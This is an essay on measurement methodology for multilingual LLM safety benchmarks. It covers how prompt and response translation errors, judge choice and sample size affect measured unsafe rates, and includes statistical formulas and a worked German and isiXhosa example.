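In tests that score right answers, translation errors mostly push the result one way. A model that misunderstands a question usually gets it wrong, and there is no opposing effect like the loss of a refusal in a safety test. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied DeepL translations of exam, science and maths questions. Eight models were 6 to 8 points less likely to answer correctly when a translation contained an error, and 6 to 11 points less likely on questions they had solved in English, though these correlations don't prove that the errors caused the drop. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, compared human and NLLB translations of four classification tests and found an average accuracy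 difference of only 2.6%. Machine translation sometimes gave slightly higher accuracy, possibly because its phrasing stays closer to English. Thellmann and colleagues also estimated that removing the errors would leave the ranking of models almost unchanged, because every model loses a similar amount. In safety tests, a prompt that is hard to understand can make one model look less safe and another look safer, as the Bengali prompts did with SeaLLM-v2 and Vicuna, so evaluators can't assume that translation errors will leave the ranking unchanged.

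## How much of a difference comes from judging the responses?

Translation can also change the unsafe rate after the target model has replied. Many teams translate the responses into English before judging them, so both the prompt and the response go through translation. An error in either step can change a label, and the step responsible can't be identified from the final rate alone.

Deng and colleagues argue that judging safety is fairly simple and "does not require high-quality translation". In their pilot, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means perfect agreement). But both GPT-4 and the people read Google Translate's English versions of the responses. If a mistranslation made a harmless response look harmful, it could have misled both, and their labels would still have agreed. The kappa shows that GPT-4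 judges English text much as people do, but it doesn't show whether the translations were accurate enough to judge safety.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose the true unsafe rate is u. The judging step, including any translation, catches a share s of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of the others. Then:

measured rate = s × u + f × (1 − u)

If the judge flags a share s of unsafe responses and a share f of safe ones, and both shares are the same for human-translated and machine-translated prompts, the measured gap in unsafe rates is (s − f) times the true gap. False flags largely cancel because they raise both rates, but the measured gap is smaller than the true one. If s or f differs between the two sets of responses, judging can produce a measured gap even when the true unsafe rates are equal.

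The table gives an invented example of each case. In both examples, the judging step catches 80% of unsafe responses. In the first, it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses for both human-translated and machine-translated prompts. In the second, it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses for human-translated prompts and 8% for machine-translated ones.

| | Human-translated prompts | Machine-translated prompts | Gap |
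|---|---|---|---|
| Same error in both: true rate | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Same error in both: measured rate | 12.5% | 15.5% | 3 points |
| Different errors: true rate | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Different errors: measured rate | 12.5% | 15.2% | 2.7 points |

The second case could arise when the same system translates both the prompts and the responses. Google Translate might choose the wrong word for a key term in the prompt, and the target model might repeat that word in a harmless response about something else. If Google Translate then turns the word back into the original English term, the response will seem to the judge to address the harmful request. A human translation would have contained the right word, so this error would affect only the machine-translated prompts.

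*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* acknowledges that errors in translating responses could raise or lower its rates. The Amazon researchers expected these errors to affect the rates equally whether humans or machines had translated the prompts. That assumption is reasonable, but they don't report testing it, and even if it holds, the true gaps may be larger than the measured ones.

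### The same responses, judged before and after translation

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured how often translating a response changes its label. They gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages. Each request came with a web address that the model could choose to open. If the model opened it, GPT-4o scored the model's final response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

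For the check, they drew samples of responses to requests in four lower-resource languages. They kept only responses that a language detector identified as being in the language of the request, and stratified each sample by type of model and by GPT-4o's original label. NLLB then translated the responses into English, and GPT-4o scored them again with the same instructions and threshold.

| Language | Responses | Harmful, original | Harmful, translated | Same label | Safe to harmful | Harmful to safe |
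|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 163 | 46.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% | 31 | 14 |
| Swahili | 148 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 83.1% | 18 | 7 |
| Lao | 75 | 49.3% | 58.7% | 82.7% | 10 | 3 |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 48.7% | 51.3% | 94.7% | 3 | 1 |

Translation raised the harmful share in all four languages. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the Igbo and Swahili increases were significant. The Lao increase was almost as large as the Igbo one, but the Lao sample was less than half the size.

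These shifts don't show how much translation would change the harmful rate of the whole test, because their size depends on the share of responses that were harmful to begin with, and stratification made that share about half in each sample. In Igbo, translation changed 36% of the safe labels to harmful and 18% of the harmful labels to safe. GPT-4o had labelled about 63% of all the scored responses to Igbo requests as harmful, averaged over the ten models. With fewer safe labels to change and more harmful ones, the same proportions would raise the harmful rate only from 63% to 64%.

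The same calculation would turn a harmful rate of 10% into one of 40%, which is hard to believe for a test like MultiJail. Most safe responses in such a test are probably plain refusals, which are easy to recognise even in a poor translation. But in an automated review of the safe Igbo responses here from the four smallest models, 71% were generic, garbled or based on a misunderstanding, and only 27% were refusals.

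Most of the disagreement was about borderline responses. When Nawal and colleagues raised the threshold for harm from 3 to 4, the labels before and after translation agreed for at least 89.9% of the Igbo and Swahili responses. A score of 3 means the model engaged with the request and offered related content without precautions. A slightly different translation can easily move a vague response across the lower threshold.

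### Which label is right?

The labels on the original responses may be wrong, so we can't assume that the translation introduced the errors. GPT-4o may have missed harmful content in Igbo that it recognised in English. Nawal and colleagues had native speakers score 400 responses each in English, Chinese and Hindi, and they gave the same score as GPT-4o on 85%, 81% and 78% of them. No native speaker labelled the Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole responses.

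A second translator, Microsoft's Azure, put 73 to 83 responses per language into English in each of two experiments. For responses to Igbo requests, GPT-4o's labels on the Azure and NLLB versions agreed 72.6% of the time, about as often as either agreed with its label on the original. GPT-4o's command of Igbo can't be the only problem, because its labels also differed between two English versions of the same response. For Swahili, the labels on the two English versions agreed more often with each other (89.2%) than with the label on the original (about 83%). That could mean GPT-4o judges Swahili differently from English, but the difference is only about five responses.

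Using a different judge moved the rates the other way. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated fewer of the original responses in the four languages as harmful than GPT-4o had, so the true rate could be above or below GPT-4o's original figure.

Nawal and colleagues also ran the NLLB check on responses to English requests when the model had been told to answer in Igbo or Swahili. Translation raised the harmful share in Igbo from 47.9% to 57.4%, much as before, so the shift can occur without a translated request. The Swahili share barely changed, from 49.7% to 49.1%, although it had risen by 7.4 points when the requests were in Swahili.

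The Swahili result is consistent with judging error that depends on the prompt. But if the two shifts did not really differ, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The web pages were also in different languages in the two experiments, so the request may not be the cause.

Translating responses doesn't affect every model equally, either. When the request was in Igbo or Swahili, the four smallest models answered in English 71% of the time and the closed models 22% of the time. If a team translates only the non-English responses, translation error would affect more of the closed models' responses. If a clumsily translated prompt also makes an English response more likely, the amount of error would depend on how the prompt was translated.

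### A check that found little change

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) also judged responses before and after translation into English, and found almost no change on average. They were measuring how much helpfulness a model loses through safety training. They gave harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, to a released model and to a version of it with its refusal behaviour removed. GPT-5-mini then chose the more helpful response. The paper's score, Safety Cost, is the rate at which the version without refusals wins, with partial credit for ties and narrow wins.

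The researchers translated the responses from Chinese, Korean and Thai with Google's translation service and had GPT-5-mini compare them again, making 2,700 comparisons across three models and three sets of questions. The released model's average win rate fell from 0.587 to 0.581, so Safety Cost rose from 0.413 to 0.419. For individual combinations of language, model and question set, the score changed by at most 0.07.

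The correlation between the original and translated results for individual comparisons was 0.78, so they did not share about 39% of their variation. Many individual judgments therefore changed. The changes mostly cancelled out in the average, but they still reversed the order of two languages. The released model did slightly better in Thai than in Korean before translation (0.572 against 0.560) and slightly worse afterwards (0.556 against 0.571).

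These results are compatible with the Igbo and Swahili shifts. Yoon and colleagues compared two responses to the same question, so if translation makes both less clear, a judge can still pick the better one. Harm labels are assigned to one response at a time, so translation can move a borderline response across the threshold. Chinese, Korean and Thai are also easier for translation systems than Igbo or Lao. The largest changes in the two studies are not far apart, since a change of 0.07 is seven percentage points.

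Nawal and colleagues also report a result closer to that of Yoon and colleagues. They had GPT-4o rescore English translations of 1,448 responses that four closed models wrote in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. They hadn't balanced this set by label, and the harmful share fell only from 57.4% to 56.3%.

### Changing the judge

Switching judges can change the unsafe rate far more than translating the responses does. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, cut the average attack success rate by a factor of four to five, to 11.22%, even though both judges had the same instructions. The researchers checked some results by hand and found that Llama Guard 3 had missed many real violations.

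Both judges rated models as less safe in languages with non-Latin alphabets, but the choice of judge could still hide a difference between translators. If Llama Guard 3 misses the same proportion of unsafe responses with human and machine translations, a five-point gap under Claude shrinks to about one point. A small gap can therefore result from a judge missing most of the unsafe responses.

Judges that are more alike can also disagree about the size of an effect. In the set of 1,448 responses above, Nawal and colleagues compared each response with the same model's English response to the same request. GPT-4o labelled 50.3% of the English responses and 57.4% of those in other languages as harmful, a gap of 7.1 points. GPT-5.5 labelled 48.7% and 54.1% as harmful, a gap of 5.4 points. The two judges agreed on 93.3% of the labels, but the gap was about a quarter smaller with GPT-5.5 as the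 judge.

### How this compares with the gap in MultiJail

The gap between human and machine translation in MultiJail was about one point, much smaller than most of these shifts. But each shift is a change in a single rate, while the MultiJail gap is a difference between two rates judged the same way, so errors that affected both rates equally can't have caused it.

The whole gap is only 27 responses, so it could arise if the judging step wrongly flagged about one percentage point more of the roughly 2,500 safe or invalid responses in the machine-translated set than in the other set. Unequal error in the other direction could also have hidden a larger gap. Deng and colleagues report no check that would show whether either happened.

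The choice of prompt translator can also have a larger effect than it did in MultiJail. Nawal and colleagues translated their requests into Hindi and Igbo with one LLM, then repeated the test with another LLM as translator, keeping GPT-4o as the judge. With the second translator, the average harmful rate of four closed models fell from 65.2% to 59.9% in Hindi and barely changed in Igbo, from 75.8% to 76.1%. The models opened the web page for a different set of requests each time, which may explain part of the drop in Hindi.

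### How to find the cause

An evaluator can judge every response in both its original language and English, then calculate the gap in unsafe rates between the two translators' prompts under each set of judgements. A gap that appears only in English probably comes from translating the responses. If it appears in both languages, the prompts may have produced different behaviour, or the judge may be making the same mistake in both.

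Native speakers can distinguish those two explanations by labelling a random sample of the original responses from each set, but a small sample will reveal only large errors. If the judge wrongly flags about 5% of safe responses, checking 200 safe responses from each set gives a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points on the difference in false-flag rates. Detecting a one-point difference would take more than 3,600 from each set.

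A cheaper option is to have native speakers read every pair of responses whose labels differ between the two translators, since only those pairs contribute to the measured gap. They should also read a random sample of the other pairs, because one of the two matching labels can be wrong.

The judge shouldn't know who or what translated the prompt. A person who expects machine translation to fail may be quicker to call a response invalid, and an LLM judge that sees a garbled prompt may judge the response differently. The evaluator can show the judge the English source prompt for every response and shuffle the responses. The native speakers who scored responses for Nawal and colleagues didn't know which model or test condition each came from. Even with these precautions, a response that repeats the translated prompt can reveal the translator, so the evaluator should check whether the gap in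 unsafe rates remains without such responses.

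## How should translators be compared, and which should an evaluator use?

In a sound comparison, every translator works from the same English prompts, and all the translations go to the same target models. This requires many responses. An evaluator who needs only one translated test set can retranslate part of it with another translator to get a rough estimate of how much the choice matters for that set.

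### Every prompt through every translator

A full comparison in one language would go as follows.

1. Before translating anything, choose the source prompts, the target models and the largest difference in unsafe rate that wouldn't matter.
2. Pick two human translators, two machine translation systems and two LLM translators. Give all six the full set of prompts. The people work separately and don't see a machine draft.
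3. Record every prompt that a translator refuses or leaves blank, and don't fill the gap with another translator's version.
4. Send each translation to at least three current target models several times, in shuffled order and over the same few days, in case a provider updates a model partway through.
5. Have a judge who doesn't know the translator label each response safe, unsafe or invalid.
6. For each source prompt, calculate the share of unsafe responses under each translator and subtract one from the other. The average of these differences is the result.

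The six translators each translate 300 prompts, and three models answer each translation five times. This gives 27,000 responses, with 4,500 pairs for comparing any two translators. The two human translators write only 600 translations in total, so most of the expense is probably in running the models and checking the judge.

An evaluator who uses only one translator of each kind could mistake a difference between two individuals for a difference between people and machines. Suppose the unsafe rates are 12% and 17% for two human translators, and 13% and 14% for two machine translation systems. The human average is one point higher, but the two people differ by five points, so the one-point gap is poor evidence about human translation in general. An evaluator needs at least two of each kind to notice this problem. Marx and Dunaiski had three isiZulu speakers, with rates from 29% to 79%, and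 even three were too few for a useful average.

The target models need to understand the language reasonably well. Qin and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 94.92% for Qwen-3-8B on MultiJail in Swahili, against 9.52% in Thai. They count invalid responses as successes, so the Swahili figure may mostly reflect the model's inability to hold a conversation in Swahili. If so, Qwen-3-8B is a poor choice for comparing Swahili translators.

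The results should include the invalid rate and the number of missing translations for each translator. If an LLM refuses to translate some prompts, the evaluator can compare translators on the prompts they all completed, then calculate how much the missing ones could change the unsafe rate.

Post-editing is easy to add to this design. If the evaluator saves each machine draft before a person corrects it and sends both versions to the target models, any difference in unsafe rates beyond chance comes from the corrections.

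### How many responses does it take?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe rates and d is the share of pairs whose label changes between translators, the approximate numbers needed are:

- unpaired responses per translator = 7.849 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
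- pairs = 7.849 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.8416)², which combines the 5% level with the 80% power. The formula for pairs corresponds to McNemar's test.

| Unsafe rates to tell apart | Responses per translator, unpaired | Pairs, if 6% of labels change | Pairs, if 12% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 190 | 380 |

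Pairing greatly reduces the number of responses needed when most labels stay the same. To distinguish unsafe rates of 10% and 11%, an unpaired test needs about 29,500 responses in total, while a paired test needs 9,400 (4,700 pairs). If the labels under the two translations were independent, about 19% of them would change and pairing would save nothing. The figure of 190 pairs is rough because it implies about 11 changed labels, too few for the approximation to be accurate.

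Guessing d is the hard part. The 6% in the table matches the earlier estimate for sending ChatGPT identical MultiJail prompts twice, and d would probably be higher with new translations.

*LLMs Lost in Translation* introduced M-ALERT, a benchmark with about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages. It reports how often a newer model's safety label for an English prompt matched its label for the same prompt in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The table shows how often the labels differed and how many pairs a one-point test would need at that rate.

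| Target model | Labels that differed from English | Pairs needed to detect one point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% to 2.9% | 1,500 to 2,300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% to 4.7% | 3,200 to 3,700 |
| Command R | 11.2% to 13.0% | 8,800 to 10,200 |
| Aya-23-8B | 25.9% to 28.9% | 20,300 to 22,700 |

These labels changed between languages. Two translations into the same language would probably change fewer labels, so planning with these figures errs on the side of caution. But the judge was Llama Guard 3, which missed many violations in the Amazon test, and a stricter judge might find more changes. A small pilot with the evaluator's own models and judge would give a better estimate than either table.

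An evaluator who wants to show that a cheaper translator is good enough needs the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the limit chosen in step 1. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing this requires about 10.5 × d / L² pairs, where d is the share of labels that change and L is the limit, both as proportions. If 6% of labels change, that is 700 pairs for a limit of three percentage points and 6,300 for a limit of one.

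Comparing human translators, machine translation systems and LLMs with one another takes three tests, and each extra test adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't real. A standard correction is to test each comparison at a third of the 5% level, which raises the required sample size by about a third.

### More responses can't replace more prompts

All these formulas assume the pairs are independent. They aren't if the same source prompt appears in several pairs, because a mistranslated word can affect every response to that prompt.

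Suppose N pairs come from prompts used m times each, and ρ is the correlation between the differences for the same prompt. The effective number of pairs is then:

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

MultiJail has 315 prompts, so reaching 4,700 pairs in one language takes about 15 responses per prompt, for example five from each of three models. If the correlation between pairs from the same prompt (ρ) is 0.1, those pairs contain as much information as about 2,000 independent ones. However many responses the evaluator collects, 315 prompts can't provide more information than 315 / 0.1 = 3,150 independent pairs. To get the equivalent of 4,700 independent pairs, the evaluator would need about 750 prompts with 15 responses each.

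I made up the value of 0.1. None of the direct comparisons reports ρ, and it could be higher for a translator that makes a few severe errors than for one that makes many small ones. An evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by calculating the margin of error directly from the per-prompt differences in step 6, treating each source prompt as one observation.

The limit on information applies only to conclusions about harmful prompts in general. If the evaluator wants to know how two translators affect these 315 prompts, extra responses keep making the answer more precise.

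With one response per prompt, M-ALERT is large enough to detect a one-point difference for three of the four models in the table above, but machines translate all of its languages well. Few test sets in low-resource languages are nearly that large, so a comparison in one such language can usually detect only differences of several points.

### How much of the translation should a person read?

An evaluator choosing a translation route today is mostly deciding how much of the text a bilingual person will see. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes one option, in which LLMs draft and revise the translations before people review them. The table compares this with the other main routes.

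| Route | Human work in each language | Published check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Write every prompt | Notable or severe problems in 11% of rated MultiJail prompts | Slips, and differences between translators |
| Machine draft with post-editing | Read and correct every prompt | No before-and-after unsafe rates | Odd wording that editors accept |
| LLM drafting and refinement | Review every prompt | Errors in 12% (Bengali) and 3% (Malay) | Refusals, and changes to the level of harm |
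| Best of several systems | Check 100 prompts | 95% judged correct in M-ALERT | Errors that every system makes |
| Machine translation with an audit | Check 100 prompts | About 97% judged correct | Errors outside the sample |
| Agreement between two translators | None | Unsafe rates moved by at most 2.4 points | Shared errors, and lost prompts |

The error rates aren't directly comparable, because each study used different raters and defined errors differently. The 11% error rate for human translation therefore doesn't mean that people translate worse than machines. Raters scored each MultiJail translation from 1 to 5, which picks up more problems than marking it right or wrong. The languages also differ, and M-ALERT includes none that is as difficult for machines to translate as Bengali.

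Human translation gives the evaluator the most control, but finding qualified people can be hard. Marx and Dunaiski had only one Kiswahili speaker. Ning and colleagues had too few people for review and annotation, which is partly why they covered only 12 languages, a number they describe as relatively small. Post-editing needs the same skills, though correcting a good draft should take less time than translating from scratch. If the draft is bad, the editor may have to start again.

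Nobody seems to have published the hours or costs of human translation or post-editing for harmful prompts. The price of machine translation hardly matters. At Google's 2023 price, translating 300 prompts of 100 characters each would cost about 60 cents per language, and translating M-ALERT's 15,000 prompts about $30. Gaikwad needed two hours for six languages, including translation, the target model's responses and the judging.

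#### LLM drafting and refinement

For LinguaSafe, Google Translate or an LLM writes the first draft. An LLM then lists the draft's errors, labels each one minor, major or critical, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the draft serves the safety test. If the score is too low, an LLM rewrites the draft. A native or near-native speaker reviews every result, and a second person reviews at least 10%. Experts check a further 5%, along with any entry the reviewer wasn't confident about.

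Ning and colleagues examined 500 randomly sampled instances. Plain LLM translation had errors in 71% of the Bengali text and 36% of the Malay, and the full process reduced these to 12% and 3%. The paper doesn't make clear whether people found the remaining errors before or after the final human corrections. If they found them after, about one in eight Bengali prompts still has an error.

LinguaSafe adapts prompts to local culture, so an "error" here could be an unconverted currency rather than a mistranslation. An evaluator who only needs a faithful translation might find fewer errors in the same drafts.

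The instructions allow the LLM to make a prompt more harmful but never less. This protects against softening, but it could also raise the unsafe rate compared with a faithful translation. For comparing languages, it would be better to ask the LLM to keep the original prompt's level of harm.

Ning and colleagues instructed their LLM translator to return one fixed English sentence if it wouldn't translate a prompt. This is worth copying with any LLM translator, because an evaluator can then count at least the refusals that use that sentence with a text search, even in a language they can't read. Ning and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

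#### Choosing among several systems

For M-ALERT, the researchers first tried using general LLMs, including Llama, to translate the prompts, but these often wrote in the wrong language or tried to respond to the prompt. The first full version of the test therefore used only OPUS-MT, a family of open machine translation models. In one prompt, the Italian and French versions lost an opening statement of hatred and kept only the milder question that followed.

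For the later version, the researchers added translations from Google Translate and TowerInstruct, an LLM trained for translation. For each prompt, they kept the translation with the best COMET score, which was Google's 67% of the time, TowerInstruct's 21% and OPUS-MT's 12%. They dropped the 0.2% of prompts for which no translation scored above 0.5.

The share of translations that human raters judged correct rose from 93% to 95%. With 100 prompts in each of four languages, that increase could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about ±3.3 points if the two samples were separate. The raters were the researchers or their close colleagues.

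This approach is reasonable for languages that several systems translate well. But evaluators can't use a test set built from three systems to measure the effect of any one of them, and the mix of systems may differ between languages. The translation with the best COMET score may also no longer contain the harmful request.

#### Filtering by agreement

When Gaikwad kept only the prompts on which two translators roughly agreed, the unsafe rates moved by at most 2.4 points.

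That is reassuring for the broad finding that the model was less safe outside English, but less so for the exact rates. These ranged from 6.7% to 10.7%, and 2.4 points is more than a fifth of even the highest. Each language had only 75 prompts, so one unsafe response added 1.3 points to its rate.

Filtering also removes prompts non-randomly, because two good translators may choose quite different words for slang, and the filter would then drop a sound prompt. An evaluator would do better to use agreement to decide which prompts a person should read first. In Gaikwad's test, six machine-labelled responses produced an unsafe rate of 24% for one group of Yoruba prompts, and no Yoruba speaker had checked them, though reading the six prompts and their responses would take very little time.

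### When 97% correct isn't enough

An audit that finds 97% of translations correct sounds like a good result. Whether it is good enough depends on the unsafe rate.

Suppose a target model would respond unsafely to 3% of prompts if every translation were correct, but 3% of the translations are faulty. The faulty prompts could change the measured rate by up to three points, as much as the rate itself. The table compares this with a model whose true unsafe rate is 30%. In the first three rows, correct translations of the faulty prompts would have drawn unsafe responses at the model's usual rate.

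| What happens to the 3% of faulty prompts | Measured rate, if the true rate is 3% | Measured rate, if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None get unsafe responses | 2.9% | 29.1% |
| 30% get unsafe responses | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| All get unsafe responses | 5.9% | 32.1% |
| All would have been unsafe, and now none are | 0% | 27.0% |

The last two rows are extreme cases, and most translation errors probably have a much smaller effect. But the second row shows how a 3% error rate could raise a low unsafe rate by about a quarter. Errors may also be more common in the slang and technical terms that make a prompt harmful. If so, a general quality check would understate the problem.

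*When Safety Speaks a Language* used Google Translate to translate questions from TechHazardQA, a set of 7,745 questions about misusing technology. In its tests, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful responses to 4.71% of Arabic prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 50.93% of Hindi prompts. A three-percentage-point shift would be nearly two thirds of the Arabic rate but about a seventeenth of the Hindi rate, so the same audit supports the Hindi figure much better than the Arabic one.

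The audit is also uncertain. If 97 of 100 sampled prompts in one language are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the whole set runs from about 91.5% to 99%. In a set of 7,745 prompts, that range means about 80 to 650 faulty translations. The reported 97% is an average over all the languages, so accuracy in one language could have been well below it.

An evaluator would have to check about 300 translations at random and find no faults to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. For a set the size of MultiJail, checking every prompt makes more sense. For a larger set, the evaluator can add extra checks on prompts with slang, euphemisms or the names of illegal goods, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the estimate for the whole set. The reviewer should also say whether each translation still asks for the same harmful thing.

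### A worked choice for German and isiXhosa

Suppose an evaluator has 300 English prompts and three target models, and plans to collect five responses per prompt from each model. The languages are German and isiXhosa.

For German, Google Translate or another established system is a sensible first choice. Most of the translations will be good, the system won't refuse to translate harmful prompts, and one German speaker can check all 300 prompts against the English and correct any that have lost their meaning.

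For isiXhosa, the evaluator should plan for a native speaker to correct every prompt and rewrite many of them. Before starting, the speaker can compare two systems' drafts of 30 prompts and pick the better system, since published quality scores aren't enough to tell which will translate harmful text better. The evaluator should also test the target models on a few corrected prompts, since some models in TukaBench often deflected even corrected prompts.

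In both languages, the evaluator then picks 100 of the 300 prompts at random, and a second person translates them from English without seeing the first translation. The evaluator runs both translations on the same models, which produces 1,500 pairs of responses per language. These invented numbers show what the results might look like.

| The 100 retranslated prompts | German | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|
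| Unsafe rate, first route | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe rate, second route | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Change in unsafe rate | +0.4 points | +4.0 points |
| Labels that changed | 3% | 12% |
| Invalid rate, first route | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Invalid rate, second route | 0.5% | 12.0% |

If the 15 pairs for each prompt were independent, the margins of error would be about ±0.9 points for German and ±1.8 for isiXhosa. If they always changed together, the margins would be ±3.4 and ±6.8. The differences for the 100 prompts show where between these extremes the true margins lie. Suppose they are ±1.5 and ±3.5.

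The German change is then between −1.1 and +1.9 points. If the evaluator had decided in advance that a two-point change wouldn't matter, the first translation is good enough, and the report can give that translation's unsafe rate for all 300 prompts along with the change on the subset.

The isiXhosa change is between +0.5 and +7.5 points, so the translation affects the unsafe rate too much for the evaluator to ignore. The invalid rate also fell by ten points, which suggests that the first version contained wording the models couldn't follow. The change could come from the second translator's skill or from working without a draft. Also testing the models on the uncorrected drafts would show what effect the first speaker's corrections had, at no extra translation cost.

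Ideally, the second translator would also translate the other 200 isiXhosa prompts. If there is no money for that, the evaluator can add the change measured on the subset to the rate for the full set. If the first route's rate were 10% on all 300 prompts, the estimate for the second route would be 14%, with a margin of at least ±3.5 points from the subset alone. The report should give both figures and the two invalid rates, because a reader who saw only the 10% would think the models were safer in isiXhosa than the second translation suggests.
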